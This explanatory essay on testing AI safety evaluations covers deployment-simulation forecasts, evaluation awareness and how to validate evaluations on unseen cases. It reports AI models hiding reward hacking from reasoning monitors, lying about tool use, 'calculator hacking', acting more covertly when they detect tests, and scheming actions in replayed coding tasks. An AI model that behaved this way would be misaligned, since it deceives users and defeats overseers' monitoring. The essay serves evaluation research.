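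### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of trouble, such as plans for reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that earns credit without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

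*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results showing that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. But features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

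Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the total rose by the same 26%, to 126. It would have failed to mention 11 of the first 100 in its reasoning, and 46 of the later 126, so the number of unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled.

In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. These mentions had been a useful indicator because nothing in training discouraged the model from writing them. Once training penalized them, the model could leave them out and still take the shortcut. According to Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason.

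Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on what it writes, since their best datasets were full of ethical explanations. But they then tested what the model did in situations unlike the training, where sounding ethical would not have been enough to improve the result.

### When the model can tell that it is a test

A model may also recognise a hidden benchmark or an audit as a test. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that encouraged cheating. The model then cheated on other graded tasks, but was no worse than usual when an ordinary user asked for help with something harmful. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible, it misbehaved on those requests too. If good behaviour can become tied to grading in the same way, a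 model could pass every held-out test and still behave badly in ordinary use.

The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports on a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, edited models' written reasoning. The models took more covert actions when the researchers removed remarks about being tested, and fewer when the researchers added them.

In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that made a model more likely to show that it recognised a test. They judged this from the conversation, so a model that recognised the test silently could have passed. Anthropic found signs of silent recognition in Claude Opus 4.6 using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool detected recognition of the test more than 5% of the time, but in most of them the model almost never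 mentioned it.

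## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour, checked after release

Giving a trained model a different test shows whether its good behaviour carries over to that test. Developers also want to know how often the model will misbehave with real users, which they can measure after release. Most safety tests don't estimate this rate, because their designers pick prompts that earlier models handled badly. A model that fails 5% of those prompts might fail one ordinary request in a thousand or one in a million.

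*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation that does produce such a number. The researchers did the work at OpenAI, so they could use real ChatGPT conversations both to make their forecasts and to check them.

### Replaying old conversations

Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and OpenAI is about to release GPT-5.4. The method, called deployment simulation, has five steps:

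1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with GPT-5.2, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply.
3. Search these replies with an automated auditing program for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions that an AI grader will follow for each kind, and record how often the grader flags GPT-5.4's replies.
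5. After the release, run the same graders on GPT-5.4's real conversations and compare the rates.

Write $r_c(X \to Y)$ for the share of replies that show misbehaviour $c$ when model $X$ continues conversations that users had with model $Y$, and $r_c(X)$ for the share in real use. The forecast is then

$$r_c(5.4) \approx r_c(5.4 \to 5.2)$$

If the grader flags 25 in 100,000 replayed replies as hateful, the forecast is 25 in 100,000. The method covers only a single reply, so it misses any change in how users respond to the new model. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

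The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team excluded business customers, developers using OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts cover a large part of real use but not all of it.

### Twenty forecasts for GPT-5.4

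For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task. The researchers registered three hypotheses in advance. The first two were that their forecasts would be more accurate than assuming GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same, and more accurate than forecasts from Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing tests made of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The third was that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies.

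The table gives some of the results, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

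The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation's forecast was within 5% of the actual rate. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a rate far below GPT-5.2's, but the actual rate tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always hundreds of times as common as others. GPT-5.2's old rates had a correlation of about 0.87 with the 20 real rates for GPT-5.4, compared with about 0.88 for the forecasts.

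### Against tests built from difficult prompts

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Thirteen of the rates for harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and Challenging Prompts correctly predicted the direction of 7.

Only four of these 13 changes come from GPT-5.4. The rest come from two other releases, and the team made those forecasts when the real rates were already available. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where every model had a perfect score on the test, so the result couldn't indicate whether the rate would rise or fall. Nobody knows before a release which changes will be large. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times. Some of those changes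 were probably due to chance, so neither method could have done very well on them.

To compare the size of the errors, the team had to turn Challenging Prompts results into rates. For each kind of harmful content, they fitted a line

$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta$$

where $x$ is the share of unsafe answers on the test and $q$ the rate in real use. They had only three earlier models to fit it to. Three points are very few for a line with two free constants, and the line sometimes went badly wrong. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers about non-violent crime on the test, which the line turned into a forecast of 0.7 in 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0.

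Williams and colleagues scored each forecast $p$ by how improbable it made the observed share $\hat\theta$ of flagged replies:

$$L(p) = -\big[\hat\theta \ln p + (1-\hat\theta)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

The simulation had a lower, and therefore better, score on six of the nine kinds of harmful content that both methods covered, and a better average. To test whether chance could explain the difference, the team considered all $2^9 = 512$ ways of switching the signs of the nine categories' differences. In 24 of them, the simulation's advantage was at least as large as in the real result, which gives $p = 24/512$, or 0.047. About three quarters of the advantage comes from non-violent crime and sexual content, so a better way of converting test results into rates might have closed much of the gap.

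### Against the assumption that nothing changes

The simulation did not beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 ($p = 0.66$). It scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. The "no change" forecast was hard to beat because GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many respects.

The result also depends on a few common kinds of misbehaviour. The simulation gained about as much on lying about tools as it lost on fabricated facts, so the two methods would have nearly tied without calculator hacking. Extremism hardly affected the average because it is so rare. The score is not weighted by how serious a fault is, although a developer might reasonably care more about a fivefold rise in extremism than about a modest rise in fabricated facts.

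Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better than a forecast of no change on 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison is unfair to the no-change forecast, which is bound to do badly on rates that changed a lot. But large changes are the ones a developer most needs to know about before a release, and a forecast of no change can never warn of them.

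### When the forecasts became final

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The conversations used to measure the real rates had ended in March, but nobody on the team inspected those rates until 21 April. Outsiders have to take this on trust, unlike in a blind contest such as CASP.

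The March forecasts, the only ones that predate the release, did not clearly beat Challenging Prompts ($p = 0.13$), while the revised April forecasts did ($p = 0.006$). After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected an error in its Challenging Prompts estimates, which raised the April p-value to 0.047. It also found that someone had copied one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 instead of 267.7, a mistake that had favoured the simulation. Both corrections made the team's own method look worse, which is reassuring, but the team warns against treating the final 0.047 as confirmation of its hypothesis.

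### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations after the release. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

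The first ratio compares old conversations with new ones under the same replay conditions. The second compares a replay with real use of the same model. If one ratio is above 1 and the other is below 1, they partly cancel.

The replay conditions caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the replay must account for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. The team suspects that it ran the model through different software from ChatGPT's, and says it has since fixed this. It expects such engineering faults to be easier to correct than errors caused by changes in what users ask.

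That is encouraging, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products released a few months apart. A model with new tools could attract different requests, and old conversations would contain few of them. OpenAI also warned that traffic could drift when it used replayed GPT-5.4 conversations to estimate harmful content from GPT-5.5. Rates also varied from week to week under a single model, often by more than they changed between models, though OpenAI was adjusting its instructions to the models during that time. Using only the most recent conversations may help.

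### Unknown faults and very rare ones

Calculator hacking, which was new in GPT-5.1, is the only new kind of misbehaviour the team knows of in ChatGPT over the period. The team's auditing program found it in a simulation of GPT-5.1's release. The test was run after the fact and covered one fairly common fault, so it is limited evidence that the program would find the next new kind.

For GPT-5.4, the third hypothesis held, since an audit of real conversations found nothing new. The 0.003% limit comes from the sample size. In 700,000 conversations, a fault at that rate should appear about 20 times and has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. But the calculation relies on the untested assumption that the audit notices every new fault that appears at least 10 times. An audit program that often misses faults would have given the same result.

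The comparison with real use has a similar weakness, because the same AI graders, based on GPT-5, measured both the forecast and the outcome. If a grader overlooks half of all lies about tools in both sets of conversations, the two figures will match, but both will be half the true rate. OpenAI had checked the graders in earlier work, but this study tests only how well the simulation predicts their verdicts. Several graders also look for signs of dishonesty in the model's written reasoning, so they could miss dishonesty in a model that doesn't write its reasoning down.

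OpenAI says its forecasts cannot cover harms rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it in the estimate. This would not help if the harm depends on an ability the old model lacked, because the old conversations may never require that ability. OpenAI therefore still uses tests designed to provoke rare failures.

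### Evaluation awareness

Tests designed to provoke failures tend to look like tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Replayed conversations should be harder for a model to recognise as tests, since real users wrote them.

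Williams and colleagues used three measures of GPT-5.2's awareness that it was being tested. They showed finished conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it. The table gives the share of conversations in which each sign appeared.

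| Sign of awareness | Real use (%) | Replayed conversations (%) | Traditional tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model calls it a test when asked | 5.38 | 5.12 | 98.9 to 100 |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018 | 0.007 | 1.2 to 26.8 (alignment tests only) |
| The reasoning considers grading or monitoring | 0.12 | 0.076 | 0.84 to 76.0 |

The copy relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. Its false alarms in real use came largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggested that the replayed rates are slightly lower because unexpected tool errors, which make a model suspicious, are less common in replays.

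The 26.8% is an average over 15 sets of scheming scenarios, and nearly all of it comes from one large set about sabotaging a safety evaluation. In eight of the 15 sets, the model never mentioned being tested, but the copy recognised almost every conversation as a test, so the first row of the table matters more than the second.

The UK's AI Security Institute tried instead to make its invented scenarios more realistic. Its *Investigating models for misalignment* describes a simulated workplace for coding agents, built on Petri. When the institute ran real tasks in it, Claude models could not reliably tell the results from real use. They could still pick out the alignment tests because the tasks themselves looked suspicious, so the situations auditors most want to observe may be the hardest to make look ordinary. Replaying avoids this problem by using users' actual requests, but those rarely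 give a model a chance to sabotage anything.

### Coding agents

Replaying is harder when a model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another AI model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

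A judge model had to pick the real continuation from a pair, one real and one simulated. At first it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the model that simulates the tools access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only network services. After that, the judge chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. The team had tuned the instructions for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so a new model is a fairer test of realism.

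OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such a case. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra and with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. The close match found with GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT did not recur here. Several models had produced the original conversations, so part of the gap may arise because Astra shows more evaluation awareness in general. OpenAI considers the 42.6% figure more informative.

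Astra took 34 seriously misaligned actions in the simulation and Sol took 73. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model showed awareness, Astra still took about 57% fewer such actions than Sol. Awareness that the models put into words therefore does not explain the improvement, though unstated awareness could explain some of it.

Apollo Research found much higher rates of awareness in its own scenarios. Astra voiced awareness in 41% to 51% of runs, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. A replay is still the more natural setting by this measure, but its advantage may shrink with newer models. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

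### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether public conversations could be used instead. They used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose makers gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their chats published. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies with the rates in real use.

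The forecasts were off by a factor of about 3 on average, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11. On the three models that both studies covered, Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations, a modest loss of accuracy for data two or three years old. Prompts from WildChat elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although the fault did not exist when people wrote those conversations. WildChat was less useful for choosing between models. It identified the better of two models on a given kind of misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

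The forecasts were much worse for six kinds of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely promising to work in the background. Errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the rest. A few extreme cases probably account for much of that difference, since nearly all the forecasts were within a factor of 11, but a second measure also showed a significant gap. The WildChat conversations they used give a model little chance to misreport a long task, since about two thirds contain at most two messages from the user and 3% consist of a single greeting.

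Outsiders also cannot usually read a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error on the dishonesty categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. Forecasts for concealed uncertainty got about three times worse, as expected, because the reasoning shows the uncertainty that the model's answer hides.

### Agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Each model answered 10,000 prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether anything in each answer was misaligned, without a list of faults to look for. Eleven of the models also appeared in a published comparison based on Petri, which used scenarios aimed at deception, resistance to oversight and other serious misbehaviour. The two rankings of these 11 models had a correlation of 0.973 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

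This is surprising, because short everyday chats seem unlikely to reveal how a model behaves under pressure. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. One is that everyday chats measure a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs how a model behaves when the stakes are high. The other is that Petri's total score mostly reflects common failings, such as making things up or complying too readily, despite its focus on serious ones. In that case, the agreement provides little evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour, and Petri's total is a less specific measure than it seems.

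The two rankings may also agree partly because both measures tend to improve from older models to newer ones. Any two scores that improve over time will rank a mixture of old and new models in a similar order. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer some of the names in the Petri comparison from release dates. A judge made by OpenAI might favour OpenAI's models, and OpenAI also made the second judge, which gave almost the same ranking.

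Comparing models of about the same age would remove most of the effect of time. Ranking them by Petri's scores for serious misbehaviour alone would help distinguish between the two explanations. If WildChat still predicted that ranking, everyday conversations would be much better evidence about high-stakes behaviour than they now appear to be.

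## How to test an evaluation on unseen cases

OpenAI could check its forecasts against hundreds of thousands of later conversations. Most evaluation designers have no such record, so they have to hold back some known cases for testing. The meaning of a good result then depends on which cases they hold back.

*How to keep it adequate* (Troost, Huber and colleagues, 2023) is a guide to validating simulations of farmers, households and other decision-makers. It explains that when a new situation differs fundamentally from the known cases, the old data can still help a scientist choose between rival explanations, but the accuracy measured on those data no longer applies.

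### Random holdout and cross-validation

In a random holdout, the designer sets aside test cases at random, perhaps 200 out of 1,000, and tunes the evaluation on the rest. Its performance on the test cases is a fair estimate of how well it will work on new cases from the same sources in the same mix. This is the right test for a grader that will keep marking the same kind of answer.

The estimate is too optimistic if the test cases resemble the tuning cases more closely than new cases will. Suppose a designer drew 12 of AuditBench's 56 faulty copies at random as a test set and tuned the evaluation on the other 44. Each fault appears in four copies, so a given test copy would have over a 99% chance of sharing its fault with at least one tuning copy. A good score would then provide almost no evidence about new faults.

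If new cases differ from known ones only in how common each kind is, designers can correct for the difference. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) multiplies an AI model's failure rate on each kind of request by how common that kind is in real use. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of prompts about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful ones. After adjusting for how often each kind appears in WildChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations, the estimated rates are about 1 and 7 per 100,000 queries, which widens the difference from twofold to sixfold. The correction works only if the benchmark's prompts are about as hard to handle as real ones.

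Cross-validation makes better use of a small collection. The designer divides it into, for example, ten random parts, tunes on nine and tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. The average score is steadier than the score from a single holdout, but it still only supports claims about more cases of the same kind. Cross-validation also suits automatic tuning much better than tuning by hand. A designer who has read all the conversations can't set aside what they learned from the test cases when rewriting the grader's instructions, whereas a program can start afresh in every round.

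### Leaving out whole groups

To test an evaluation on a new group of cases, the designer has to keep a whole group out of the tuning. *Fusing Earth observation embeddings and spaceborne terrain with meteorological forcing* (2026) describes a method for predicting flood depths, tested on the marks that floodwater leaves behind. A random split put marks from the same storm and neighbourhood into both the training and test data. The method did far worse when the researchers held out 11 whole storms, although the two test sets were almost the same size. But any storm that supplied more than 5% of the data, such as Hurricane Harvey in 2017, stayed in the training set, so the test did not include a new storm with as many marks as Harvey.

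Doctors face the same issue when they try to predict which patients a drug will help. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) used data from five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, with four-week results for 1,513 patients. They trained statistical models to predict remission from 217 variables, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests at the start of the trial. The table shows balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.50.

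| Test | Average | Range | Results better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the patients used for training | 0.72 | 0.66 to 0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within one trial | 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Trained on one trial, tested on another | 0.54 | 0.48 to 0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.58 | 2 of 5 |

Two thirds of the fall from 0.72 to 0.54 appeared within a single trial, so most of it was ordinary overfitting. Moving to another trial still removed more than half of the small advantage over guessing that cross-validation had found. The cross-validation score of 0.60 may also be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same cross-validation to choose among 400 settings.

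Chekroud and colleagues suggest three explanations. The trials may have enrolled different kinds of patient, the data may have lacked something important, such as patients' social circumstances, or the outcomes may depend on how each trial was run. A trial's procedures are the same for all its patients, so splitting one trial's data can't reveal how those procedures affect outcomes. The trials differed a lot, and one enrolled only teenagers. But the researchers found little evidence that predictions carried over even between the most similar trials, and training on four trials instead of one didn't help.

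This kind of test supports a claim about new groups like the ones left out. It provides only as many independent tests as there are groups, five here. The designer also has to decide what counts as a group. In a safety evaluation, a group could be a type of fault, a family of AI models or a source of prompts. This choice matters because a suite that works on a new type of fault may still fail on a new family of AI models.

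### Splitting by time

A designer can also tune on older cases and test on later ones. This keeps information from the future out of the tuning and resembles how people will use the evaluation. *EvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of river-flow prediction, trains AI models on data from 1986 to 2010 and tests them on data from 2011 to 2022. It also includes a US government simulation, whose developers may have calibrated it on some of the test years. Several neural networks still scored higher than the simulation. If the simulation had scored highest, the possible overlap would have made its lead hard to interpret.

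Test cases that are newer than the training data can still come from the same sources. *AIFL* (2026) tests a global river-forecasting system on flows from 2021 to 2024, but only at measuring stations that also supplied training data. Too few stations had recent records for the developers to hold some out as well. The test therefore supports trusting the system's forecasts of later flows on known rivers, mostly large ones, but not on rivers without a station. Protein–ligand benchmarks that rely on a cutoff date have a similar weakness.

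### Splitting by condition

To test a claim about conditions outside the calibration data, the designer can split the known cases so that the calibration and test cases differ in the same way. Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed this for simulations that calculate a river's flow from rainfall. Hydrologists usually calibrated a simulation on some years and tested it on others. Klemeš argued that if they want to use it in a drier climate, they should calibrate it on wet years and test it on dry ones, which he called a differential split-sample test. For a river with no measurements, they should calibrate it on one river basin and test it on another. The hardest of his four tests changes both the basin and the climate. Klemeš considered passing the relevant test necessary for trusting a simulation, but not sufficient.

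Hydrologists often score such tests by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency,

$$\text{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (\hat{Q}_t - Q_t)^2}{\sum_t (\bar{Q} - Q_t)^2}$$

where $Q_t$ is the measured flow on day $t$, $\hat{Q}_t$ the simulated flow and $\bar{Q}$ the average measured flow. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that is no better than giving the average every day scores 0.

More than twenty years later, only the ordinary split was in standard use, according to *Crash tests for a standardized evaluation of hydrological models* (Andréassian, Perrin and colleagues, 2009). The paper reports results for one simulation on 600 French river basins, scored on the square roots of the flows so that floods count for less. The median score was 0.80 with the ordinary split and 0.79 with contrasting climates. It fell to 0.55 in a new basin, where a quarter of the scores were below 0.17, and to 0.54 when both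 the basin and the climate changed. Changing the climate made almost no difference in France, so a designer can't assume that a split by condition is always the hardest test.

Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2012), in *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions*, studied 216 basins in southeast Australia, where rainfall varies more. They calibrated three simulations on every available ten-year period and tested them on every other period that didn't overlap. They divided each error by the same simulation's error when calibrated on the test period, much as Gould and colleagues did with density functionals. When the two periods had similar rainfall, the error was typically 18% to 20% above that minimum, and when the calibration period was 15% wetter than the test period, it was 30% to 40% above. Simulations calibrated in wet periods predicted too much water in dry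 ones. When rainfall differed by 10% to 20%, the predicted total flow was typically wrong by about 20%.

Testing every pair of periods also showed that changes in average temperature had no comparable effect on the error, and that changes in rainfall hardly affected it in some basins. Coron and colleagues could not find a property of the basins that explained why. *Robustness of Process-Based versus Data-Driven Modeling in Changing Climatic Conditions* reports that accuracy in 161 European basins also generally fell further as conditions moved away from the calibration climate.

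A simulation that fails a test may still be repairable. Fowler, Peel and colleagues (2016), in *Simulating runoff under changing climatic conditions*, re-examined 282 apparent failures in Australia. In 155 of them, the same equations worked acceptably in both dry and wetter periods when given different constants. The usual calibration had chosen the constants that scored best in one period, missing others that scored nearly as well there and much better in the other. Because the new search used both periods, it showed that good constants existed, but not that anyone could have identified them in advance. Still, an evaluation designer might keep several graders that do about equally well on known cases and check where their verdicts differ on new ones.

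Some researchers do the opposite of Klemeš's test. *A Gated Catchment Hydrology Model (GCHM) for Physically-Interpretable Rainfall-Evapotranspiration-Runoff Simulation* (2026) describes ranking the years by total flow and putting the wettest and driest in the training data. This is a sensible way to build a simulation that seldom has to extrapolate. But every test year's flow then lies within the range of the training data, so a good score provides no evidence of how accurate the simulation would be in a year drier than any on record.

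### How many unseen faults are enough

Suppose a designer freezes an auditing tool, tries it on 14 faults that played no part in its development, and finds all 14. If the tool's true miss rate is $m$, the chance of this perfect result is $(1-m)^{14}$. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-m)^{14} = 0.05, \qquad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/14} \approx 0.19$$

The result is therefore compatible with a tool that misses nearly one fault in five. If the tool had missed one of the 14 faults, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 30%. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 faults without a miss, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

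AuditBench's 56 copies might seem to provide almost enough. But they share 14 faults, with four copies of each, and a tool that finds flattery in one copy will probably find it in the other three. Those three add little evidence about whether the tool would find a fifteenth fault. A standard correction for grouped data gives the number of independent cases they are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{56}{1 + 3\rho}$$

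Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the results for copies with the same fault. If the four copies always agree, $\rho$ is 1 and the 56 copies count as 14 independent ones. If $\rho$ is 0.5, they count as about 22, and any correlation above 0.2 puts the number nearer 14 than 56. The correlation is probably below 1, since the results depended partly on how the team planted each fault. Even so, treating the copies as independent would be far too confident, because it would lower the bound for a perfect result from 19% to about 5%.

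The calculation also assumes that the 14 faults are random draws from all the faults the designer cares about. AuditBench chose the faults and planted them in two ways, so at best the bound covers other faults that it might have planted in the same ways. Testing the tool on thousands more such faults could bring the bound close to zero, but the tool might still miss most faults that arise by accident.

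Few safety benchmarks address either problem. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, typically without a margin of error. They also found that 81% test only for risks the designers had defined in advance, and just 34% state which risks they leave out.

### Flagging cases outside the tested range

However carefully designers test an evaluation, its users will eventually apply it to something unfamiliar. An automatic warning would let a person check those cases. One approach is to measure how far a new case lies from the calibration data. Checking each feature separately can miss an unusual combination. Suppose a designer tuned a grader on conversations in which length and the number of tool calls tend to rise together, with a correlation $\rho$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are a new conversation's values, in standard deviations from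 the average, its Mahalanobis distance is

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

If length and number of tool calls have a correlation of 0.9, a conversation two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of about 2.1. An equally long conversation whose number of tool calls is two standard deviations below average has a distance of 8.9, although neither value is extreme on its own.

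A designer could instead measure the distance from a new case to the nearest known one, as Škrinjar and colleagues did for ligands. Both methods depend on choosing the right features. In Mandler and Weigand's turbulence tests, closeness to the training data predicted accuracy poorly. A large distance is a good reason to check a verdict, but closeness is only weak evidence that the verdict is right.

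Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, attaches an error rate to such judgments. Suppose people and an automatic grader have both scored 99 conversations that nobody used for tuning. The designer ranks the 99 differences between the human and automatic scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th, say 1.5 points. If the next conversation is interchangeable with the old ones, its human score has at least a 90% chance of being within 1.5 points of the grader's. This is because the new difference is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined list, and 90 of those places fall within the limit.

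The same idea can turn a distance into a warning. With $n$ known cases that played no part in setting up the distance measure, the designer calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of known cases at least as distant as the new one}}{n+1}$$

If a new conversation is further out than all 99 known ones, $p$ is 0.01. A rule that flags every case with $p$ of 0.05 or less would mistakenly flag at most 5% of ordinary cases.

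Old and new cases are interchangeable if shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. The assumption that they are interchangeable fails when users start asking for different things, or when an AI model behaves differently because it recognises a test. A warning system can still detect this, since a low $p$ is evidence that the new case is different. The failure is a serious problem for the 1.5-point range, however, which can be much too narrow for a new kind of case without any sign of this in the calculation.

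The 90% is also an average over all cases. If 80% of conversations are easy and the range is right for 99% of those, it could be right for only 54% of the difficult ones and still reach 90% overall.

Designers can sometimes check whether a correction is likely to carry over to new cases before they have answers for those cases. Huang, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Determining a priori a RANS model's applicable range*, changed one term of a turbulence model at a time and recorded how much the result changed in each of several flows. A term that changes the result by 10 in each of two flows is consistent, while one that changes it by 2 in one flow and 18 in the other has the same average effect but depends heavily on the flow. They expect a correction to carry over only if the average change is large and the standard deviation is less than half the average. In their example, tuning a consistent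 term to one flow also worked for the others they tested, while tuning an inconsistent term worked only for the flow it was tuned to.

A suite designer could borrow this check by rewording a grader's instructions and measuring how much the verdicts change on different kinds of conversation. If the change varied between kinds, that would be a reason not to trust a revision tested on only one of them. A similar change across all kinds still would not show that the new verdicts are right.

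### What to keep secret

Developers who know what a test contains can train their AI models for it, so test designers often keep part of it secret. Stanford AIMS Lab distinguishes three things designers could hide: the items on the current test, the distribution they draw those items from, and the quality they want to measure.

Hiding the test items stops developers from training on them. Each published score still reveals a little about the items, though methods such as the reusable holdout and the Ladder limit how much. The main drawback of hiding the items is that outsiders can't look for mistakes, such as the wrong official answers that reviewers found in Humanity's Last Exam. Publishing each batch of items and replacing it with a new one lets outsiders check them, but each batch also gives developers another sample of the distribution.

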